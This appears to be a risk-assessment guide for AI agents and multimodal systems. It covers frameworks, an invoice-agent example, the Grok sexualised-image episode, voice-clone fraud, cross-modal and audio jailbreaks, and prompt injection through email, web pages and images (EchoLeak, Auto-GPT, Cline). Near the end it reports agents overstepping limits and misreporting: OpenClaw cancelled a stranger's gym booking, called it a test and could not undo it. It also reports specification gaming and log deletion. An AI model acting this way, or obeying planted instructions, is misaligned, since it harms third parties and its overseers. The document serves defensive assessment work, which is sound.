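Khoo and colleagues assessed two hypothetical systems. A research agent with three capabilities had 38 applicable risks. With thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, 10 remained, and these required 17 controls. An agent that builds web apps had seven capabilities and 48 applicable risks, of which 25 remained, partly because its owner had set a lower threshold for likelihood.

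The framework would be useful for the invoice agent because it lists image handling and business transactions separately, so the manufacturer would consider both. But the worst danger comes from combining them, since a stranger's picture could trigger a payment. Khoo and colleagues leave risks from combined capabilities to the end, among the "residual risks" that remain after controls. PPC Land reports that the Berkeley profile instead tells assessors to account for such combinations while mapping the risks. Doing this earlier is better because the organisation can still change the design.

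The thresholds can also exclude a serious risk. Under the research agent's settings, an event with the maximum impact of 5 would drop off the list if its likelihood were 3.

### The TrustX classification

The TrustX framework, from the Responsible AI Institute, assigns a system to one of three risk tiers. The user scores the system from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions. Five concern what the agent does: its autonomy, the scope of its decisions, whether its actions set off further actions, its authority to act, and its control over other agents. Three concern the possible damage: how many systems the agent reaches, how widely a failure would spread, and whether anyone could reverse the damage. The other four cover memory, the sensitivity of the data, the harm from combining data, and the routes by which data can leave.

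The formula averages the scores, (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n, where n is the number of dimensions that apply. The tier then follows from these rules:

- Tier 3 (high risk) if any dimension scores 3, or if the agent's autonomy is L5
- Tier 2 (medium risk) if the highest score is 2, or if the average is at least 1.5
- Tier 1 (low risk) if every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5

Autonomy of L3 or L4 can also lift a borderline system from Tier 1 to Tier 2.

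This formula gives every dimension the same weight, although Liu and colleagues describe it as a weighting formula. The average never affects the tier, because it cannot reach 1.5 unless at least one dimension scores 2, and that score already puts the system in Tier 2. The highest score therefore sets the tier, unless the autonomy level raises it.

Using the highest score is reasonable because, as Liu and colleagues argue, many low scores should not cancel out one serious danger. Their example question-answering system averages only 1.42 but is placed in Tier 3 because it may handle regulated data. The drawback is that too many systems can end up in the top tier. Four of their seven examples are in Tier 3 and none is in Tier 1, so the tiers would give an organisation with fifty agents little help in deciding which to look at first.

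The scoring is a bigger problem. Liu and colleagues describe transaction agents as systems that execute purchases and payments, yet their example, an invoice agent, scores 1 for authority to act, which the rubric reserves for "read-only or advisory" systems. It also scores 1 for reversibility, so it falls in Tier 2, below the question-answering system. By the rubric's wording, it should score 3 on both dimensions and fall in Tier 3. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective, but here the same kind of agent could change tier depending on who scored it.

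TrustX also has no dimension for the kinds of input a system takes, so replacing typed forms with photographs would not in itself change any score. Its checklist of additional factors includes financial transactions, but the checklist affects only the controls TrustX recommends. An organisation could use TrustX for a quick first sort, provided someone else checks the scores. GovTech's framework is more useful for working out what could go wrong.

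### The operational design domain

The operating envelope that Khlaaf borrowed from automated driving is formally called an operational design domain. For a car, its conditions can include geography, time of day and road features, according to *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026). A car's domain might be motorways in daylight and dry weather. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) reports that the EU's aviation safety agency extends the concept to any AI-based system, and a German specification from 2025 applies it to railways.

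Hsu and colleagues define a finance agent's domain by its use case, data, scope of operations, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure. The invoice agent's domain might be euro invoices from existing suppliers in the EU. Defining the domain limits what the manufacturer has to test. It also shows when the agent should stop, because Hsu and colleagues expect an agent to notice a request from outside its domain and then halt, refuse or ask a person. The agent can easily recognise an invoice in dollars, but an invoice forged in an existing supplier's name is harder to recognise because the forger will make it look genuine.

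Whether a domain can set limits for a general-purpose system depends on what the organisation has built with it. Khlaaf wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use, and compares this to aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design rather than flying machines in general. This approach works for the invoice agent, which uses a general-purpose model for only one job.

Listing intended uses works badly for an agent that has no particular job. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) cites ChatGPT's agent mode and the Microsoft Copilot built into Windows, which can watch a screen and control the mouse and keyboard. A list of their intended uses would be endless or exclude almost nothing. Hsu and colleagues see the same difficulty in the platforms on which bank employees build their own agents. One such platform, at the payments company Stripe, connects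 an agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools.

One approach is to limit what any agent on the platform can do. The platform's software restricts autonomy, makes certain actions unavailable and prevents each session from accessing data it isn't authorized to use. Testers can disprove the claim that these limits hold by finding a single session that exceeds them. The limits give no assurance that any agent does its job well, but for a general-purpose agent they are a more realistic boundary than a list of purposes.

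Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) objects to fixing an agent's scope in advance. Agents choose tools, request permissions and delegate tasks in ways that nobody specified at deployment, so it recommends software that checks each action as it happens. The article promotes its author's own catalogue of 48 controls. The objection is a good reason to describe an agent's access instead of its expected steps. The invoice agent may take different steps each time, but it can pay only from accounts it can access. The description should also include any ability to request more access.

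### The invoice agent's description

The manufacturer's finished description could fit on one page.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Pay approved supplier invoices by the due date |
| Accountable owner | The finance manager |
| Model | A general-purpose model that the developer hosts and can replace without notice; the manufacturer records the version and date |
| Volume | 10,000 invoices a month |
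| Input | Emails and images of invoices, from suppliers or anyone else who has the address |
| Output | Payments, emails, changes to supplier records |
| Tools | Email, accounting software, the bank's payment service |
| Permissions | Read and send mail from one mailbox; edit supplier records, including bank details; pay up to €500,000 per invoice from one account |
| Memory | Keeps notes on each supplier |
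| Network access | Email to any address, the accounting software and the bank; no web browsing |
| Other agents | None in the company, but some suppliers use agents to answer email |
| People affected | Suppliers and their staff, the finance clerks, people named in emails |
| Actions it cannot undo | Payments and sent emails |
| Autonomy | L4: asks the finance manager about invoices above €500,000 |
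| Operational design domain | Euro invoices from existing suppliers in the EU |

The manufacturer has discussed capping payments at €10,000 but has not yet done so. The description has to cover the system as it is, so it lists €500,000.

Some of the dangers appear only when someone reads several rows together. For example, anyone can send the agent an image, and the agent can edit bank details and then pay €500,000, with no approval required at any step.

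The autonomy entry also looks more reassuring than it should. If two invoices a month exceed €500,000, the finance manager sees those two and the agent handles the other 9,998 as if it were at L5. The manufacturer should record beside the autonomy level how often the agent asks for approval.

### When to assess the system again

A description can become wrong without anyone noticing. Suppose a clerk asks the IT department to give the agent a web browser so it can look up suppliers' addresses. The agent can now read instructions planted on any website and has a new way to send data out, even though the request sounds harmless.

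An agent's permissions can be wrong from the first day. If the IT department created the agent's account by copying a clerk's, the agent may have inherited access to a shared folder of personnel files, even though the request form listed only one mailbox. On a platform, the same mistake can spread. Hsu and colleagues warn that an overly broad credential template would affect every agent built from it.

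A model update is harder to spot because it can change the system's behavior while almost every row of the description stays true. For example, the old model may have referred blurred totals to a clerk, while the new one fills in a guess.

Hsu and colleagues list changes that would ordinarily void an assessment:

- a new use outside the original domain
- a new class of action with more serious consequences
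- the removal of a critical control
- new access or a new owner
- new ways for agents to delegate to one another
- a change to the model or harness that could alter the behaviour already tested

The listed rules are proposals, and the paper does not check them against past incidents. Liu and colleagues suggest similar triggers, including new integrations and wider access to data.

Some changes require a new assessment, some only a partial retest, and some neither. If the manufacturer changes the logo in the agent's emails, it doesn't need to retest anything. If it starts accepting invoices with an unusual layout from a new supplier, it should test the agent on that layout. Adding the web browser requires a new assessment because it changes the agent's tools, inputs and network access.

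These triggers work only if somebody notices the change. Hsu and colleagues suggest that an assessment could also expire after a set number of days unless someone renews it. The manufacturer could choose ninety days and compare the agent's real permissions with the written ones at each renewal. It should also ask the developer for a contract term requiring notice before a model update, because in ninety days the agent could process about 30,000 invoices on a model that nobody at the company has tested.

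## Finding harms that come from images, sound and video

An assessor who tests only with typed text will miss some of the harms a multimodal system can cause. An image editor can create a fake nude image of someone who has never used it, and a speech generator can imitate a finance director's voice. Photographs can reveal more than the sender meant to share. A harmless picture can also change the meaning of a harmless question. The invoice agent reads images but does not generate images or speech, so the first two harms need other examples.

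### The Grok episode

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok's account to alter photographs of real women and children so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, reports that interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok produced 4.4 million images over the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

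AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) quotes "put her in a bikini" as an example of the short requests users made. A filter that checks only the text has little basis for blocking this request, since the same words would be fine for a cartoon or the user's own holiday photo. The harm depends on who is in the picture, whether that person agreed and who will see the result. An assessor therefore has to test the request, the uploaded picture and the place of publication together.

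Three groups counted the images. The Times used one AI model to find women in its sample and another to judge whether each image was sexual, and staff checked a selection by hand. *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, from The Decoder, notes that the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, also used AI to help sort its sample. The third count comes from AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

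| Count | Sample | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Times | 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| CCDH | 20,000 random images from 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65%, or about 3 million of 4.6 million |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 images, published on 5 January | People in minimal attire | 53% of images |

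The results differ partly because the groups counted different things. CCDH, for example, counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as "sexualised". None of the three descriptions mentions a check on consent, so the totals do not show how many images were non-consensual or how many people they harmed. The totals are still good evidence of scale, because the groups used separate samples and methods and all found that a large share of Grok's output showed people sexualised or barely dressed.

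The figure for children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to more than 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and the software may also have misjudged some ages. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, presents the estimate as a minimum, writing of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. AI Forensics reported that 2% of its images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. This share includes images that were not sexualised, so it is not directly comparable with CCDH's, which is about a quarter as large.

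On 8 January, X limited Grok's image creation on its platform to paying users, and the following week it said Grok's account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. An assessor has to test every route to a model, because a safeguard on one may be missing from another.

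Taking posts down worked poorly. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Images from deleted posts also remained accessible by direct link.

### The regulators' response

Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*.

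Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) lists the duties at issue, which include preventing people from seeing illegal intimate images, removing such images quickly, and updating the risk assessment before making a significant change to the service. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

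The European Commission opened its own case in January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) reports that the Commission is examining whether X assessed the risks of Grok's features before adding them to the platform. The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images* reports that Ireland's data protection authority also opened an inquiry.

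The Commission's case was still open in early December. Vergnolle's study of X's paperwork found that none of X's three published annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or closely related to it. X may contest that, but either way, an assessor should treat a new image editor as a reason to assess the network again.

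### The EU ban on intimate imagery

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers video and audio. It was introduced by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus that also postponed the high-risk duties.

The ban applies to a provider whose system is meant to make such material, as "nudifier" apps are. It also applies if the system has another purpose, such as general image editing, but such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The regulation's preamble suggests safeguards including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering the output and acting on reports of abuse. It treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state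 of the art, demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely, and withstand foreseeable attempts to bypass them that need no significant technical modification.

A provider needs test results as well as a policy. Testers should try ordinary rewordings and repeat each request several times, because a failure that appears in one run out of twenty is still reproducible. They can use synthetic faces or photographs that adults have donated for the purpose. They should take legal advice before testing anything to do with children, since producing the material can be a crime even in a test.

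A deployer breaks the rule only if it uses a system for the purpose of making such material. An advertising agency that uses a poorly protected image editor for lawful adverts does not break the rule. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

The ban does not cover every harmful image. It covers realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and the preamble excludes partly nude pictures that show neither, so many of the adult bikini pictures in the Grok counts may fall outside it. A separate ban covers child sexual abuse material. A clothes shop's website might show customers how garments would look on them. If a man uploads a photograph of a colleague and chooses lingerie, the result may be lawful under the ban but still humiliate her, so the shop should include that harm on its list.

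*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the ban's first day. The sites had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Ten sites were also tested with a realistic AI-generated picture of a person. None rejected the picture because of its content, eight began undressing the person without payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

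The test does not prove that the sites broke the law, because the picture showed nobody real and the ban protects identifiable people. But the sites' main safeguard seemed to be a box that users ticked to confirm they had consent, which they could do without having it. Under the preamble, a system intended for intimate images should collect consent reliably from the person depicted.

According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, national authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban. The Commission has also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they are doing to stop such apps spreading. Its draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027, so providers do not yet have final guidance on what counts as adequate.

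### Cloned voices and faces in fraud

In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, transferred about HK$200 million (US$25 million) to fraudsters. He had at first suspected that an email he received was a scam, but he stopped doubting it after he joined a video call with fakes that looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and several colleagues.

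One large case doesn't show how often this happens. Totals for losses to voice cloning may be too high or too low, because a victim who hears a familiar voice on a bad line often cannot tell whether it came from software or a human mimic. Experiments on detection give more reliable numbers. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones*, played people recordings of real and cloned voices. Listeners judged a clone to be the same person as the real speaker about 80% of the time, and correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. Listeners in an experiment also expect fakes, which a clerk at work usually doesn't.

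Deepfake detection software does worse on new fakes than on old ones. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tested openly available detectors on video, audio and images that had circulated in 2024. Compared with older test sets, the detectors' scores on a standard accuracy measure fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts. Generators have improved since, so a supplier that quotes a detection rate should say which fakes it tested on and when it collected them.

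Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose a company receives 10,000 calls a month, of which 10 use a cloned voice, and its detector catches 90% of the clones and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine calls. It will catch 9 clones and flag about 500 genuine calls. Fewer than 2% of the alarms will be real, and staff will soon learn to ignore them.

An assessor should look for two separate hazards. If the system produces speech or video, someone may use it to imitate a real person, so testers should check whether it will copy a voice without evidence that the speaker agreed. If the system or its staff accept speech or video as proof of identity, they may accept a fake. The manufacturer faces the second hazard even though its agent cannot process audio. The agent refers invoices above €500,000 to the finance manager, and if she can approve one by phoning a clerk,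 anyone who sounds like her could do the same.

### What a picture or recording reveals

Some systems can work out facts that nobody gave them. In *PIGEON*, Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023) trained a model to guess where street-level photographs were taken. More than 40% of its guesses worldwide were within 25 kilometres of the right spot. The model used only what the pictures showed, so removing the location data that phones store in image files would not have stopped it.

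Images can also reveal information about health. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs via Deep Learning*, trained a model on eye scans from 284,335 patients. The model estimated a patient's age from a scan alone to within 3.26 years on average and could usually identify the patient's sex, which eye doctors had not thought possible. Patients who agree to an eye scan may not know that they are also disclosing signs of heart disease. Both models were specialised research systems. Their results show what information the pictures contain, but an assessor still has to test what a particular product can extract.

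Identifying a stranger often takes several tools. In 2024, two Harvard students connected camera glasses to a face-search website and a language model, all publicly available, and used them to find the names and home addresses of strangers on the street. A chatbot that refuses to name a person from their face can still help identify them if it reads out their name badge or has a search tool that can match the picture.

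These harms are easy to miss because a harmful answer can score well on an accuracy test. For example, a system that correctly identifies where a photo of someone's front garden was taken could help a violent person find a former partner who is hiding from them. Wrong answers can also hurt people, such as a man whom the system confidently misidentifies as the thief in a security video.

To test for this, staff can photograph places and objects they already know the facts about, strip the location data, and ask the system the questions that a stalker, an employer or an insurer might ask. They should also record anything it reveals without being asked. For recordings, they should check whether the system comments on a speaker's accent, mood or health. The invoice agent needs a version of this test because it keeps notes. If a supplier photographs an invoice on a desk beside a hospital letter,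 the agent might store the diagnosis in its file on that supplier.

The AI Act prohibits emotion recognition in workplaces and schools and the untargeted scraping of facial images, as National Law Review notes. Where emotion recognition is lawful, Article 50 requires the deployer to inform the people exposed to it. The Act has no similar rule for a general chatbot that guesses where someone took a holiday photo, though data protection law may apply.

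### Harmless parts that combine

A filter that checks text and images separately can miss harms that come from the combination. Suppose someone photographs two bottles of cleaning fluid, one containing bleach and the other an acid, and asks, "Can I use these together on the bath?" The filter will pass both the question and the photo because each is harmless on its own, but the user could be poisoned if the system answers "yes".

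*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early benchmark built around such pairs. A later benchmark, *MSTS* (Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025), has 400 test prompts in 40 hazard categories. Each prompt combines a text and an image whose full unsafe meaning is clear only when they are seen together. Several openly available models gave clearly unsafe answers. Models were safer when given the same prompts as text alone, and less safe when the prompts were not in English.

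Assessors should be suspicious of good scores, since some models were "safe by accident". They gave harmless answers because they had not understood the prompt. A model that cannot read the label on a bottle of bleach will not give dangerous advice about it, but a later version that can read the label might. Testers should ask the model to describe the picture before they treat a harmless answer as evidence of safety.

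Sound has the same weakness. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, gave five models harmful questions in speech and in text. The openly available models answered harmful spoken questions 69% of the time on average. They also found that unrelated background noise could weaken safeguards against typed questions. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025), in *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*, varied the language, accent and acoustics of harmful requests. Their audio-only attacks in several languages succeeded 3.1 times as often as text-only ones.

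A likely explanation is that developers mostly used typed examples to train the models to refuse. The models understand spoken requests well enough to answer them, but the refusal training does not carry over to speech. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products, but an assessor can easily repeat the comparison on the system under assessment.

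The tester writes a set of requests that the system should refuse and presents each one typed, spoken, as a picture of text, and split between words and an image. If the system refuses 190 of 200 typed requests but only 150 when the same requests are spoken, the typed result overstates its refusal rate for spoken requests by 20 percentage points. The tester also needs a set of harmless requests, because a system that refuses every photograph would pass the first test but be useless. For most products, it is sensible to start with everyday dangers such as cleaning fluids and medicines. Visual help with laboratory work needs specialist testing. Instructions hidden in an image are dangerous mainly when the system can act on them.

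### What labels can and cannot prevent

Article 50 of the AI Act deals with deception. Besides the duties on chatbots and emotion recognition, it contains two on synthetic content, and both have applied since 2 August 2026:

- Providers must mark AI-generated output so that software can detect it. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply.
- Deployers must tell people when a picture, recording or video is a deepfake, meaning that it resembles a real person, object, place or event and would look authentic. They must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

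A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June, sets out how to comply. Mondaq, a website that carries law firms' articles, reports that the Commission found the code adequate in July but said that following it does not conclusively prove compliance. A lighter rule applies to work that is evidently artistic or satirical, where the disclosure must not spoil the audience's enjoyment.

The Commission's guidelines followed on 12 November. *Label Me This* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Jones Walker, picks out several points that affect assessors. A deployer cannot rely on the provider's hidden marking, because people can't see it. An advertising image that makes a product look better than it is counts as a deepfake, while routine colour correction generally does not. An AI agent must disclose that it is artificial and say on whose behalf it is acting. The invoice agent's emails should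 therefore name the manufacturer and state that an AI agent sent them. A notice such as "Services on this website use AI" would be too vague.

Labels work best when the content's creator is willing to be honest. If a travel agency uses a synthetic presenter in an advert, a visible label tells viewers that the presenter is synthetic. Labels would not have helped the employee at Arup, because fraudsters do not label their calls. The hidden marking might help if the fraudsters used a tool that adds it and the call software checked for it, but fraudsters can choose a tool that does not add it.

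A label also does not protect someone shown in a fake nude picture, because her colleagues may share it even if they know it is fake. The guidelines confirm that labelling does not make unlawful content lawful. Nor does a label prevent harm when a system locates someone's house or gives bad advice about bleach, because that harm does not come from mistaking synthetic content for real.

Labels can even mislead. Jones Walker cites research on misinformation warnings, which found that people may trust unlabelled items more when some false ones are labelled. Nobody has established how far this applies to AI labels, but it is a reason not to treat an unlabelled picture as genuine.

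An assessor can test labels on the actual product. They save an output, crop it, compress it, take a screenshot and post it on another platform, checking after each step whether people can still see the label and software can still find the marking. For audio, they can play the clip through a loudspeaker and record it again. If a screenshot removes the label, the provider may still have met its duty, but the assessor should not count the label as protection against deliberate deception.

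### A checklist by input and output

The manufacturer needs only the first two rows and the last, because those match its description of the agent. A company that later adds a new kind of input or output should then consult the matching row.

| Input or output | Harm to look for | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Input: photographs | The system reveals a location, an identity or a health condition | Use staff photographs with known answers and no location data |
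| Input: pictures of documents | The document is a forgery, or the background shows private papers | Submit altered invoices and cluttered desks, then check what the system accepts and stores |
| Input: speech | The system answers spoken requests that it refuses in writing | Give it the same requests typed and spoken, in several accents and languages |
| Input: live voice or video used as proof of identity | A fake caller gets approval | Have testers imitate a colleague who has agreed to it |
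| Input: text with an image | Two harmless parts lead to a dangerous answer | Use everyday hazards split between words and picture, and check that the system understood both |
| Output: edited pictures of people | Someone appears undressed, humiliated or in a false scene | Use synthetic or donated adult photographs, and try every app and website that reaches the model |
| Output: new images and video | Viewers take a fake event for a real one | Crop, compress and repost the output, then look for the label and the marking |
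| Output: speech | Someone copies a voice without permission | Ask for a consenting colleague's voice without giving proof of consent |
| Output: text about people in a picture or recording | The system names the wrong person, or stores a guess about someone's health or mood | Compare its answers and its saved notes with the known facts |

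## Finding harms that come from taking action

An agent can act before anyone has reviewed its decision, so an assessor who reads samples of its output will find some problems too late. A better method is to go through the agent's possible actions and ask how each could hurt someone.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and agencies in the other four Five Eyes countries, recommends System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for finding harms that come from taking action. Analysts use STPA to look for hazards in how a system's parts interact, even when no part is faulty. They ask what would happen if the system failed to take an action, took it when it shouldn't, took it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stopped too early or too late.

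These questions reveal four hazards in the invoice agent's payments. The agent could overlook an invoice, leaving a small supplier unable to pay its staff. It could pay for goods that never arrived, pay into a new account before an employee has verified it, or keep paying a monthly bill after the contract has ended. The overlooked invoice is the easiest hazard to miss, because people who worry about an agent's actions tend to forget that failing to act can also cause harm.

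### The five categories in the Five Eyes guidance

ASD and its partners sort the risks of agents into five categories: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability.

Privilege risks come from an agent's access. People often grant broad access for convenience and never reduce it. The guidance gives the example of a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. An attacker who steals the secret key an agent logs in with can also impersonate the agent.

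Design and configuration risks exist before the agent does anything. In the guidance's scenario, a customer support agent looks up account details. The organisation adds another company's scheduling component without properly reviewing its access, and the software checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker who later takes over the component can use sensitive account functions because the permissions granted at start-up still apply. The attacker then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds because the organisation has not separated its agents properly.

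Behaviour risks arise when an agent does something that its access allows but its owner did not want. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might turn off security updates because they require a reboot. This is specification gaming, in which a system achieves the stated goal but defeats its purpose. Behaviour risks also include deception by the agent and manipulation of the agent by attackers.

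The guidance's main scenario for the behaviour category could equally illustrate privilege. A malicious insider asks an agent that installs security patches to also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes them. It did what the insider asked, but it should have refused because the insider was not entitled to ask. The categories overlap quite often, so an assessor needn't spend long deciding which one a hazard belongs to.

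Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world. The guidance describes planning, retrieval and execution agents that pass unclear subtasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce false results, which others accept as true. One agent selects a malicious tool, which sends harmful instructions back into the system. Tool descriptions can contribute to this, since agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions.

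Accountability risks arise when an organisation cannot work out why something happened or who should answer for it. If three agents each contributed to a payment decision and kept separate logs, no single log contains the full explanation for the payment. Repeating the task may not reveal the cause, because an agent can respond differently to an identical prompt. Poor accountability mostly makes other harms worse. For example, an unpaid supplier has to wait while the manufacturer finds out what went wrong.

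The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The invoice agent can pay €500,000 without approval, so using it goes well beyond that advice. If the manufacturer runs the agent anyway, it should write down why.

### The confused deputy

In the guidance's privilege scenario, an organisation uses an agent to handle procurement approvals and messages to vendors. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. It reviews these permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Over time, other agents begin to rely on the procurement agent's output and trust its actions.

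An attacker takes over a low-risk tool that the agent uses. Through the tool, the attacker sends the agent carefully worded requests, which the agent carries out with its own authority. It changes contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert, because it has permission to do both. The audit logs show a trusted agent apparently doing its job, so the organisation takes longer to discover the attack.

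In this pattern, which security engineers call a confused deputy, a trusted program uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. A hotel receptionist with a master key can make the same mistake. If a stranger says he has locked himself out of room 12 and the receptionist believes him, he can get in even though he has no key and the lock works properly.

An assessor can use a grid to look for confused deputies. The rows list everyone who can put text or pictures in front of the agent, and the columns list the agent's actions. The assessor marks each cell where the agent can take the action but the person could not take it directly. For the invoice agent, the row for "anyone with the email address" has marks under "change a supplier's bank details" and "pay". The manufacturer should investigate those two first.

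### How prompt injection works

Prompt injection is a confused deputy attack in which the deputy is a language model. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the cause. A developer combines their own instructions with outside material in one prompt, then relies on the model to keep them apart. But the model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, and it has no secure boundary between instructions and data.

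In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score each CV against the job requirements. One candidate hides an instruction in his CV to approve him for interview, and the model may follow it.

David C's title compares prompt injection with an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can reliably prevent the older attack by making the database treat everything in the form as data. He argues that prompt injection may never have an equivalent fix, and advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" it. A filter that blocks known phrases is weak because an attacker can reword the instruction endlessly.

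Planted instructions can reach an agent by several routes:

- **Email.** Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An outsider sends an email with hidden instructions, and an employee later asks Copilot to summarise the thread. Copilot instead sends earlier emails and attachments to the outsider. The employee never clicks a suspicious link.
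- **Web pages.** Sotiropoulos also cites work by the security firm Positive Security on Auto-GPT, an early agent. During a routine task, the agent read a page that told it to download and run a script, and it did so.
- **Images.** The instruction can be a caption, a sign in the background or faint print on an invoice. A filter that scans only the typed part of an email will not see it.
- **Memory.** If the agent saves planted text in its notes, nobody may connect a later action with the original message.

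David C repeats a simple rule from an online discussion: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, the invoice agent could not pay anyone while reading a stranger's email, although doing so is most of its job. The manufacturer would have to have one part of the system read invoices and another decide whether to pay. Even if the manufacturer does not separate the work, the rule helps identify which inputs deserve the most attention. Only testing can show how often the agent obeys instructions planted in those inputs.

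### Mistakes, hijacking and uninstructed action

An agent could send money to the wrong account because it misread a digit, obeyed a fraudster's email, or found that an old account number made the payment go through faster. An assessor has to look for each cause separately.

An agent makes a mistake when it attempts its assigned task and gets it wrong. *AI agents behaving badly*, published by the accountants' professional body ICAEW, summarises a Financial Times report about Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business let Kiro try to resolve an issue by itself, which disrupted a cost-analysis system for 13 hours. Amazon blamed misconfigured permissions and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. A mistake by the agent and a fault in its permissions could both have contributed, since an agent can carry out a bad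 fix only if its permissions allow it. To find mistakes in advance, an assessor can ask what would happen if the agent got each step wrong.

A hijacked agent serves an outsider's goal. Cline, which makes a coding agent, used AI to sort bug reports and requests from the public. The AI Incident Database records that an attacker reportedly used prompt injection against this system, and a weakness in how Cline's build process stored files, to obtain credentials for publishing the software. On 17 February 2026, someone used them to publish an unauthorised version that installed a separate agent, OpenClaw, on users' computers. Cline revoked the credential the same day. It said that OpenClaw was not malicious and that it had found no evidence of exposed user data. Because even an agent with a seemingly low-risk task, such as sorting bug reports, can give an attacker a way towards publishing credentials,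 an assessor should ask who can write to the agent and what it can reach.

Uninstructed action occurs when an agent pursues its user's goal by taking a step nobody asked for. The best-known everyday example is from August 2026 and involves the agent OpenClaw. Schneier on Security's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) describes how an Australian named Andrew asked OpenClaw to book gym classes. Within minutes it found a way to book several weeks ahead, well beyond the gym's limit. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked if the agent could move him to the top. It removed the person in first place, described this as a test, and told Andrew he had moved up to third.

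The gym's booking system had not checked whether a request to cancel a reservation came from the person who held it. Andrew asked the agent to undo the removal, but it replied, "Bad news – I can't add them back", according to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*.

ASD (2026) issued a statement on the case on 11 August and classed it as specification gaming. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) called it Australia's first known autonomous AI hack, triggered by an "innocuous request". The request to book a class was innocuous, but the request to jump a queue was less so, because Andrew could reach the top only if others moved down. Still, he asked whether it was possible, and the agent answered by doing it. (He works for a company that sells AI products, so he is not a disinterested witness.)

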